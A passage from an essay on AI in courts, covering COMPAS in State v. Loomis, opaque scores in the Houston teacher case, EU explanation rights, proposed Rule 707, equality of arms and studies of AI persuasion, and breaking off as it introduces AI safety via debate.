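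Volokh suggests starting with arbitration, where the parties can agree to an AI decision-maker. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. The software summarises each side's case, the parties check the summaries, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award. Consent removes much of the legitimacy problem because the loser chose the procedure, but only when the loser had a real choice, which a defendant in court does not have.

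### How many people have to understand?

Few citizens could follow a judgment on the taxation of corporate bonds, so if public reason required most citizens to understand every judgment, it would demand something courts have never provided. Tax rulings may be acceptable because some independent people understand them and can object, as with expert advice on drinking water.

This is a reasonable account of how tax judgments work. Accountants, academics and lawyers for other taxpayers read them, and some of these readers would benefit from exposing a mistake. The loser can hire one of them to explain the ruling. Almost any able citizen could also learn to read it, given a year and a good teacher, and then stop relying on the specialists. That isn't possible with the 4,000 steps if no amount of study would let a person follow them.

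The more people can follow a judgment, the more likely someone is to notice its mistakes. If each independent reader has a 5% chance of noticing a particular mistake, three readers have about a 14% chance between them, and fifty have about 92%. The second figure is optimistic, because tax lawyers with the same training tend to miss the same things. But a judgment that fifty strangers can follow is still safer than one that only three people can, even if most of the fifty never find a mistake.

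So public reason can probably accept a ruling that most citizens don't understand, as long as a varied group of people do and are free to say what they think of it. A court could make this a rule of evidence. Before relying on the AI advocate's argument, the patent judge could require at least one expert whom neither side pays to explain in their own words why the conclusion holds, and to answer the loser's questions. If the expert could do this, she would be relying on expert evidence, as judges often do. If no expert could, the side with the AI advocate would not have proved its case.

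## Secret and opaque scores in court: State v. Loomis and after

An expert can explain the winning argument only if allowed to see it. American judges and officials have used scores from commercial software whose makers refuse to say how it works. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could consider such a score when sentencing a man to prison.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

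Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report that state officials then prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, which run from one to ten and cover pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

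The officials had cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor nonetheless urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and his scores. The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in prison.

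Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on the basis of due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away a person's life, liberty or property. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but could not check the scores because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. He also claimed a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS describes groups, and objected that the program took his sex into account. A defence expert testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

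### What the court allowed

All seven justices upheld the sentence. On accuracy, they distinguished a 1977 case in which a Florida judge had imposed a death sentence partly on information that the defence never saw, because Loomis had the same pages as his judge. Those pages listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, so he could have corrected any mistakes and pointed to any other facts that made the scores misleading.

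The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections warned its staff that someone who had never been violent could score high for violence, and expected them to disagree with the program in about 10% of cases. But the justices thought a score could still help a judge who was free to disregard it. Because the method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how the program used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, and the state thought it only compared men with other men. The court held that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him.

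The justices did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores,
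- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people,
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk,
- nobody had yet tested the program on Wisconsin's own population, and
- Northpointe designed it for prison and probation officials, not for sentencing.

The judge who sentenced Loomis did not know of these cautions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence anyway, because the judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

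### Why a warning is not enough

*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman 2016) argues that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The court's warnings are easy to criticize. Suppose a judge reads that some studies question the scores of minority offenders, and the black defendant in front of her has a score of eight. The warning doesn't help her decide whether to treat it as a seven, treat it as a five, or leave it alone. It may make her more cautious about every score, but she can't tell from it which scores are wrong.

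The defendant needs contestability, a party's practical ability to find out what a decision rests on and to challenge it. Loomis could dispute the information entered into COMPAS, for instance by showing that the police had arrested him ten times, not twelve. He could also dispute the score by describing how his life had changed. But he could not argue that COMPAS gave too much weight to a factor such as an arrest at sixteen, because he did not know what weight it gave.

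The justices also had trouble understanding COMPAS. Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but wrote separately that this had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She also objected to the court's refusal to accept a brief from Northpointe because, she wrote, the court "needed all the help it could get."

The court's main defence is that the scores hardly mattered. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction is hard to enforce. A judge who later says the sentence would have been the same without the score may be right, but people are poor at knowing what influenced them. If the scores have no influence, there is no reason to show them to the judge, and if they have some, the defendant has a reason to want to check them. One could reply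 that a minor influence needs only a minor safeguard, as when a judge hears a neighbour's opinion of the defendant. But the defence can ask the neighbour to explain that opinion, and it cannot do the same with a COMPAS score.

### The Houston teachers

Ten months after *Loomis*, a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas was less tolerant of a secret score. Houston's school district had rated teachers by their pupils' test results and dismissed some based on the ratings. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), nine teachers and their union argued that this violated due process.

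The software company SAS calculated the scores by comparing the progress of a teacher's pupils with the Texas average, then dividing the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A teacher who scored −1.99 got the second-lowest of five ratings, and one who scored −2.01 got the lowest. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

Neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS's software worked, and the district did not audit the results. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score without paying SAS to repeat the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could check her own score only with the data behind every other score.

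Smith followed a 1982 ruling about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The appeal court held that their chance to question the laboratory's director was not a substitute. Smith thought the teachers were in the same position and allowed their due process claim to proceed. When the district said it could not reveal SAS's trade secrets, he answered that SAS could keep them, but the district would then have to give up the policy. The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

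The ruling was narrow. Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had done its own calculation correctly with the right data. He rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" and the teachers' own expert accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. A teacher could therefore demand the means to check the calculation, but not a better measure or a reason to trust this one.

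The courts in Wisconsin and Texas reached different results partly because the scores counted for different amounts. Low scores were an official ground for dismissal in Houston, and Smith did not believe officials could freely ignore them, whereas Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence. Loomis could also check all 21 of his answers, while a Houston teacher could not see most of the data behind her score. Even so, it is odd for a person to have a stronger claim to check a score that threatens their job than one a judge cites while sending them to prison.

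### Secrecy, difficulty and what nobody can explain

Northpointe knew how COMPAS worked but kept it secret. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished this kind of secrecy from two other obstacles to understanding an algorithm. The first is that most people lack the training to read a program. The second is that some machine-learning models work in ways that match no reasoning a person could state, so even their designers cannot explain them in words. Courts sometimes treat these three obstacles as one problem, but they need different remedies.

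The remedy for a secret program is disclosure to the public or, if the company has a genuine commercial interest in secrecy, only to the parties under a court order. Sometimes a court could do without the program. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. A defendant could understand and dispute a formula like that without help.

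Publishing SAS's code would not have been enough in Houston, because a history teacher would still have needed a statistician to find a mistake in it, and few teachers could afford one. When the difficulty is technical, people need expert help, and the state needs to provide it for those who can't pay.

Neither remedy is much use if nobody can explain the model. A billion numerical settings would give neither a defendant nor an expert anything to dispute. But a court can still ask for the system's record on past cases with known outcomes. One common measure is how often the program gives a higher score to a person who reoffended than to a person who did not. Random guessing would achieve 50%. A 2010 study for California's prison department put COMPAS at 70% for reoffending in general, though a 2007 study for the same department had found no sound evidence that the program predicted reoffending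 there.

Outsiders can sometimes check how accurate a scoring tool is without knowing how it works. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of about 10,000 defendants in one Florida county with their later criminal records. It reported that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this finding.

However, a score's track record describes groups. If 65 of every 100 people with Loomis's scores reoffend, a judge has reason to be careful with him, but neither the judge nor Loomis can tell from this whether he is one of the other 35. To argue that he is, Loomis would have to show what is different about his case, which is easier if he knows what the score already takes into account.

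Nothing was secret in the patent case, because the loser received all 4,000 steps of the AI advocate's argument. Engineers might help with the technical difficulty. If they can't follow the argument either, the loser has only the record and can draw little from *Loomis* or the Houston case.

### What European law requires

The European Union has gone further towards a right to an explanation. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with serious effects that computers make without human involvement, and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind them. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes the resulting right to an explanation as implicit. Two rulings from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, have made it more definite.

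A lender refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating company, gave them a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating a score automatically is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender would have been unable to.

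*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer who was refused a ten-euro-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the company that ran the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. The company may be able to do this by telling customers how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, but not by sending a complicated formula or describing every step, because most people would understand neither. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

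This ruling addresses both secrecy and technical difficulty. If it had applied to Loomis, Northpointe might have had to tell him that with six earlier arrests instead of twelve, he would have scored a six instead of a nine (the scores are invented). He could then have asked the judge whether arrests that led to no conviction should count for so much. Such an explanation is possible even for a model that nobody can put into words, because someone can change one fact and run the model again. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a method called LORE that uses such trials to produce simple if-then rules for a particular decision. These rules describe what the model does but don't show that it is right to do it.

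The two rulings cover only decisions based on personal data, so they would rarely help a company that loses a patent suit, and a separate directive governs how police and criminal courts use data. They also apply only where the computer effectively decides. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even if an official made the final choice. It lets a person demand a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers systems the Act classes as high risk, including those that help judges interpret facts and law. A private party's AI advocate is not on that list, so the loser in the patent case could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation of the winning argument.

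Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most provisions, including Article 86, apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for those used in courts. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, the GDPR is the safer basis for anyone who wants an explanation sooner.

### The stalled American evidence rule

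In the United States, a party can try to keep a machine's conclusion out of the trial. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, but it doesn't clearly apply if nobody offers the machine's output as an expert's opinion. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

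The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, proposed a new Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. The rule would hold machine-generated evidence to the same standards as expert testimony, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

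In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being, and rewrote it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side in advance. Under the committee's note, judges should usually reject the output of systems that nobody can explain, but may admit it if, for example, validation studies show a low error rate. They should also consider whether the opponent and independent testers have had access to the system. The draft therefore uses all three remedies, and accepts a good record in place of an explanation only in exceptional cases.

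Proposed Rule 707 may never become law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to consult technology experts in October, but by November officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Bellin would instead treat statements by AI as hearsay. Courts generally do not let a witness repeat what someone else said to prove that it is true, because the other side can't question that person. The law makes exceptions for statements that seem trustworthy for other reasons, and Bellin thinks this system would suit AI surprisingly well. The committee had set hearsay law aside because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But that is also a fairly good reason to exclude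 the program's statements.

Neither approach would have helped Loomis, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. They may not cover AI advocates either, since an advocate's arguments are not evidence. The loser in the patent case could try to object that some of the 4,000 steps are really expert opinions about engineering, and that no expert has vouched for them.

### Principles, short reasons and a second look

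Explaining every decision by a complex system may be impossible, and Abiri argues that it may also be unnecessary. Institutions could publish stable principles about what their system is meant to do and what it will not do, send a short letter in plain language when a decision has serious consequences, and offer a predictable way to have the decision reviewed, with an answer to the points the person raised. Abiri thinks these steps can give people what they need to accept the system's authority as rightful.

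The proposal is attractive for decisions made in large numbers, such as benefit claims, where a letter and a quick review would catch many simple mistakes. Loomis's case shows its weakness, because he had something close to all three and still could not find out whether the program had weighed his record sensibly. Northpointe published a guide to COMPAS, his judge told him briefly why he was going to prison, and the state's highest court reviewed his case, but the justices could not find out either. Abiri might reply that COMPAS was explicable and Northpointe should have explained it, but a review of an inexplicable system would have the same problem.

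If nobody can say why the system decided as it did, whoever writes the letter may use a plain sentence, such as "your record suggests a high risk", that describes a typical case and not this one. The recipient could refute that sentence without affecting the decision, as with the two-page summary of the AI advocate's argument.

A second look is most useful when the reviewer can decide the case without the system. An official could decide a benefit claim from the file alone, then compare the result with the system's. In the patent case, a second judge could hear the case argued only by people, and might notice if the AI advocate's conclusion was strange. That would require a second trial, so courts could do it only for a sample of cases or for those with the most at stake.

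### Does trust show that a ruling deserved it?

Abiri focuses on perceived legitimacy and draws on the American psychologist Tom Tyler. In the 1980s Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the law and their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the authorities depended more on whether they thought they had been treated fairly than on whether they had won. They cared about having a chance to speak, having a neutral decision-maker and being treated with respect. This helps explain how courts can rule against half of all litigants and still keep most people's support.

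But people may feel fairly treated by a procedure that ignores what they say. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind and two colleagues, some students could comment on their work targets only after the experimenter had set them. These students still rated the procedure as fairer than did students who could not comment at all.

A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin applied similar ideas to AI in court. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that 859 British adults imagined losing a case that a court had decided with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

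| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

In the study, explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the effect. Even with an explanation, average confidence in the process was just above the midpoint of 4, emotional trust was below it, and participants still leaned towards appealing.

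Participants only imagined losing their house, and people who had really lost one might be harder to reassure. More importantly, the explanations could have raised trust in a wrong ruling just as much as in a right one, because learning in general terms how the AI works doesn't help a participant tell whether it made a mistake in this case. The Houston court quoted an earlier ruling that gives due process two purposes, to make people feel fairly treated and to prevent mistakes. An explanation can achieve the first without doing anything for the second.

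People can also overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI reading aid for court judgments with an ordinary PDF, using 16 readers with no legal training. Readers using the aid finished faster and felt that they understood the decision better, but their comprehension scores did not reliably differ. A study this small could have missed a modest gain in comprehension, though it did detect the gain in perceived understanding.

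The fall in people's intention to appeal could therefore be good or bad. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and the court was wrong in 100 of them. The invented figures below compare an explanation that only reassures people with one that helps them find mistakes.

| | People who appeal | Of these, wrongly decided | Share of appeals that should succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 600 | 60 | 10% |
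| Explanation that only reassures | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Explanation that helps people find mistakes | 450 | 80 | 18% |

Both explanations reduce appeals by 150. The reassuring one leads 15 more people to accept a wrong decision, while the useful one leads 20 more people to challenge one. A survey might well find that those 15 trust the court more.

A court could try to tell the two apart by checking whether a larger share of appeals succeeds after it starts giving explanations. This works only if the appeal judges can recognise mistakes. In cases like the patent case they could not, so few appeals would succeed whether the rulings were right or wrong.

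## When only one side has a superhuman advocate

An appeal is also a poor remedy for a party whose lawyers were no match for the other side's. The loser in the patent case, for example, may have had only two human lawyers and three weeks to answer the AI advocate's 4,000 steps. That party could claim a breach of equality of arms, the fair-trial rule that neither side may be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. But judges developed the rule for ordinary inequalities, such as a missing witness or a lawyer one side can't afford, and it allows many of them.

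### Two men at a meeting

The usual test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993). Dombo, a Dutch company, said that its bank had orally agreed to raise its credit limit by 1.6 million guilders, and the bank denied it. Only Dombo's managing director and the manager of the bank's local branch had been at the meeting. Dutch law then barred parties from testifying in their own cases, and the courts treated the director as if he were the company. The branch manager had no such status at the bank, so he could testify. Dombo dismissed its director to get around the rule, but a judge decided that the dismissal was a sham. Dombo then lost because it had not proved the agreement.

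The European Court of Human Rights held by five votes to four that this was unfair. Each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. The two men had negotiated as equals, so the judges found it hard to see why only one could give his account. The Dutch Supreme Court had thought the problem manageable, since a judge could bear in mind how close a witness was to one side, but the majority in Strasbourg did not think this corrected the unfairness.

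However, they refused to award Dombo damages because they could not say whether it would have won if its director had testified. A party can therefore show that a trial was unequal without showing that the inequality changed the result. This would help the loser in the patent case, since nobody can tell how the case would have gone if that side had had a better advocate.

### Two campaigners against McDonald's

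Lawyers of very different ability face each other every day, and courts seldom treat the results as unfair. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005) made the limit of that tolerance clearer. Helen Steel, a part-time bar worker earning about £65 a week, and David Morris, an unemployed single father, belonged to a small group that campaigned with a leaflet called "What's wrong with McDonald's?". McDonald's sued them for libel in 1990.

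Steel and Morris defended themselves because English law offered no legal aid for libel cases. The trial lasted 313 court days, the longest in English history, with 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. They had to prove that the leaflet was true, including claims about diet and disease that English judges had considered too complicated for a jury. McDonald's had specialist barristers throughout and, by one estimate, spent more than £10 million. Steel and Morris raised about £40,000 in donations. Volunteer lawyers drafted their defence but spoke for them only three times during the trial.

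They made mistakes that a lawyer would probably have avoided. The day before one appeal hearing, they dropped six of their seven arguments, wrongly believing they could raise them again later. They could not afford daily transcripts at £750 a day, so for much of the trial they cross-examined witnesses without an up-to-date record of the evidence. Even so, they proved several of the leaflet's claims, including that McDonald's exploited children through its advertising. They failed to prove others, and one ended up owing £36,000 and the other £40,000.

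The European Court of Human Rights found that the trial was unfair even though the English judges had done their best. It also said that a state need not spend public money to make the two sides completely equal. Whether someone needs a lawyer depends on what they stand to lose, how complicated the case is and how well they can represent themselves. The journalist John McVicar had lost a similar complaint about his own libel trial. He had only one main allegation to prove, the trial lasted about two weeks, and a specialist solicitor had helped him before it and on appeal.

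There are good reasons to put up with some inequality. The English Court of Appeal pointed out that large companies have legal rights too, and that nobody could settle those rights if judges stopped every trial that was too complicated for one side. Giving both sides equally good lawyers would mean either paying for everybody's or forbidding people to hire good ones. Judges can also make up for part of the inequality. In the McDonald's case, the trial judge reworded the campaigners' questions to witnesses, and the appeal judges did their own legal research to supplement the campaigners' arguments. But the judges in Strasbourg thought that, in a case of that size, this help was no substitute for an experienced lawyer who knew the case.

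A judge can give that sort of help only if she understands what is going on. She can reword a clumsy question because she sees what the questioner is after. The judge in the patent case doesn't know where the AI advocate's argument is weak, so she can't help the other side attack it.

### How large the gap could become

Good human lawyers are better than bad ones, but the difference is limited. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether AI exceeds the human range, with 6,923 members of the public and methods fixed in advance. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated it again. The table gives the average change in opinion,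 compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Yet the AI's lead over them (4.6 points) was larger than their lead over random members of the public (3.6 points).

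Practising against the AI improved the debaters' results by about one point, which could have been chance. They did as well as the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a human pace, in replies of about 55 words that took a minute and a half to arrive. Without that restriction, it sent nearly 300 words in under a second.

The advantage seems to have come from the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to suspect the partner of making things up.

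In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average gift by about 7p, while the AI increased it by 21p.

Nobody in these conversations answered the persuader on behalf of the other side, whereas a judge has a duty to hear both parties and has longer than 14 minutes. Human lawyers also have weeks to write a brief, so the AI's speed would matter less than it does in a live chat. Rapport and standing may matter more in a courtroom, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. The AI's effect on opinion had shrunk to about 2 points when they asked people again five to ten months later, but a verdict stays in force even after the argument's effect on the judge has faded.

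*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) came closer to a trial by having two advocates argue against each other, although its judges were AI systems too. It used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Four AI models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and 20 AI judges (different models, or the same model on different settings) chose the winner. Advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so if argument quality had made no difference, each would have won about half the time.

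The stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time. For most judges, the widest gap was between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released only about eighteen months apart.

These win rates understate what a party gains by changing advocates. Let *A* be one party's chance of winning with the stronger advocate and *B* its chance with the weaker one. The stronger advocate works for each side equally often, so its win rate is

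*w* = ½*A* + ½(1 − *B*)

and therefore

*A* − *B* = 2*w* − 1.

If *w* is 58%, swapping the advocates changes the party's chance of winning by 16 percentage points. The change is 42 points if *w* is 71% and 80 points if *w* is 90%.

This doesn't mean the AI judges were too easy to persuade. A judge who could not be persuaded would not be giving anyone a hearing, and Suttle and Lillis do not claim to know how persuadable a judge should be. They also could not count mistakes, because split appeals have no agreed answer. It is harder to excuse that the AI judges changed between 11% and 58% of their decisions when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in which the parties appeared.

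They leave the comparison with human judges to future work. People may react differently. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, so it isn't clear what a human ranking would look like.

### A £7,000 debt

Litigants in 2026 often used AI more modestly. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, said a client owed her £7,000. She used Garfield AI, an English law firm that recovers small debts with an AI system. The software wrote her claim, answered the client's counterclaim, drafted four witness statements and prepared the papers for trial, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. In May a judge at Wandsworth County Court awarded her the full sum.

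The Law Gazette reported that a human barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case at the three-hour hearing and that the other side also had a barrister. Much as in *Dombo*, the parties disputed whether they had made an oral agreement and on what terms. A judge can follow such an argument no matter how the papers were written.

Taquidir's case is better evidence that AI can narrow the gap between parties than that it will widen it. She paid Garfield about £400, according to NDTV. The firm's chief executive, Philip Young, said she could not afford lawyers and there would have been no case without the software. Steel and Morris might have gained even more from such help. An AI system could have searched the 40,000 pages for them and warned them not to drop the six arguments, though it could not have paid their witnesses' expenses. Cheap help can also cause problems. In another small claim, Judge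 Grimshaw (2026) called a separate hearing about how a party's solicitors had used AI to prepare an appeal.

But wealthy opponents can buy AI as well. *Dombo* requires that a party have a reasonable opportunity to present its case and not be at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. Cheap AI improves the opportunity but need not reduce the disadvantage. McDonald's outspent the campaigners by about 250 to one, and nobody knows how much more persuasive that would make its case if both sides spent the money on AI.

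### The same AI for both sides

The obvious remedy is to give both sides access to the same advocate, with the state paying for those who can't afford it, as it does with legal aid. The loser in the patent case would then have had a real chance of finding a flaw in the 4,000 steps.

But two copies of one system are equal only if they start with the same information. Suttle and Lillis made a model argue against itself after giving one copy a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. That copy led in all eight comparisons, with 51% to 68% of the wins. Most of these leads were small enough to be chance, but chance alone is unlikely to have put the briefed copy ahead all eight times. A company with a team of engineers would presumably brief its copy much better than a lone inventor could.

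The company supplying the advocate would also become very powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides use the best AI, influence may pass to the companies that build it, because they can decide which positions their systems will argue for. For example, a company that supplied both advocates in a patent suit could have a conflict of interest if it owned similar patents.

Copies of one system may also miss the same mistakes, so the judge could learn little about one copy's argument from the other's failure to object. Letting each side choose among several comparable systems would reduce both the supplier's power and the shared blind spots. The two advocates would then be only roughly equal, but the rule has never required exact equality.

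### Limits on length and time

Judges often restrict the length of written arguments, and the experiment with the slowed-down AI gives them a reason to be strict. But the advocates in the experiment by Suttle and Lillis had the same 300-word limit, and the stronger ones still won more often. The two results are compatible, partly because one audience was human and the other was not, and partly because a word limit stops an advocate from overwhelming the audience with material but not from choosing better points. An AI advocate could write a thousand short arguments, try them out on a simulated judge and file the one that did best.

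A limit would do more for the judge's understanding than for equality. It would force the AI advocate in the patent case to give the judge an argument she could follow, but a party whose sound case needed the long argument would lose. Limits can also deprive people of useful information. Participants in the chat experiments felt they had learned less from the restricted AI.

The weaker side needs more time. A court could give its two human lawyers six months instead of three weeks. This would help if they only needed longer to understand the argument, but not if no amount of study would let them follow it.

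### A critic who works for the court

A court could also appoint its own expert or AI system to look for mistakes in both sides' arguments. If 30% of arguments like the AI advocate's contain a fatal flaw, as in the earlier example, the silence of an opponent who would find one flaw in ten reduces the chance only to about 28%. If the court's critic would find half of the flaws, independently of the opponent, and also reports nothing, the chance falls to

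(0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.16.

This is a large improvement, though a well-equipped opponent would do better still. The calculation also assumes that the judge can recognise a real flaw when the critic points it out, but she may not if the AI advocate has a long answer ready.

The critic would not act for the weaker party, either, so it would not decide which defence to run, which witness to call or when to settle. Judges went out of their way to help Steel and Morris, but the trial was still unfair. A critic would therefore do more to prevent wrong verdicts than to satisfy the rule on equality of arms.

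### Disclosure

The simplest remedy is to require parties to disclose their use of AI, but a label alone would probably achieve very little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In Taquidir's case, Garfield's name was "all over the court papers", Young told Legal Futures, and the judge made no comment. Like the warnings Wisconsin requires on COMPAS reports, a label may make a judge wary without showing her what to be wary of.

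Disclosing what went into the argument would be more useful. The loser in the patent case would benefit from seeing the documents the AI advocate relied on, and even more from a list of the weak points the AI had found in its own client's case. Lawyers would fight hard over that list. McDonald's claimed legal privilege over its private investigators' notes, but the judge ordered it to produce them with some parts removed. A party's exchanges with an AI advocate have a good claim to similar protection, because people need to be able to ask their lawyer in private whether they are in the wrong.

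### Would two equal advocates be enough?

Suppose the loser in the patent case had an AI advocate as good as the winner's, with the same information and enough time. The complaint about inequality would disappear. The verdict would probably be more reliable too, because the opponent's failure to find a flaw would be stronger evidence that the winning argument was sound. How much more reliable depends on whether opposing AIs lead a judge who knows less than they do to the right answer, which researchers have begun to test.

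If they don't, equality only makes the contest fair between the parties. A medieval duel between equally strong champions could be fair, but it did not show who owned the land. The judge might even find her job harder with two excellent advocates than with one. Each could produce thousands of objections to the other's argument and thousands of replies, and she would have to choose between them without being able to tell who had the better of any exchange. The loser would know that the contest had been even but would still have no reasons for the result.

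Equal AI advocates could also take control of the case away from the parties. Taquidir could follow what Li said about her agreement, and could have corrected him if he had got it wrong. Clients often don't understand their lawyers' more technical points, but the lawyers can usually explain enough for the client to decide whether to continue, settle or give in. If no one at either company understands the argument its AI is making, neither company can make those decisions sensibly or notice when its AI has abandoned the point the company most wanted the court to hear.

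## AI debate experiments in which the judge knows less than the debaters

AI safety researchers study whether a judge can pick the right side when both sides know more than she does, because people increasingly have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check. One proposal is to have two such systems argue in front of a person, much as in a trial. Researchers can test this on questions whose answers they already know, so the experiments offer some direct evidence about whether two equal AI advocates would lead a court to the truth.

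### One disputed step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the proposal as a game in which two equally able AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is mainly meant for training. A system that plays it many times learns whatever wins, and Irving and colleagues hope this will be honesty, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

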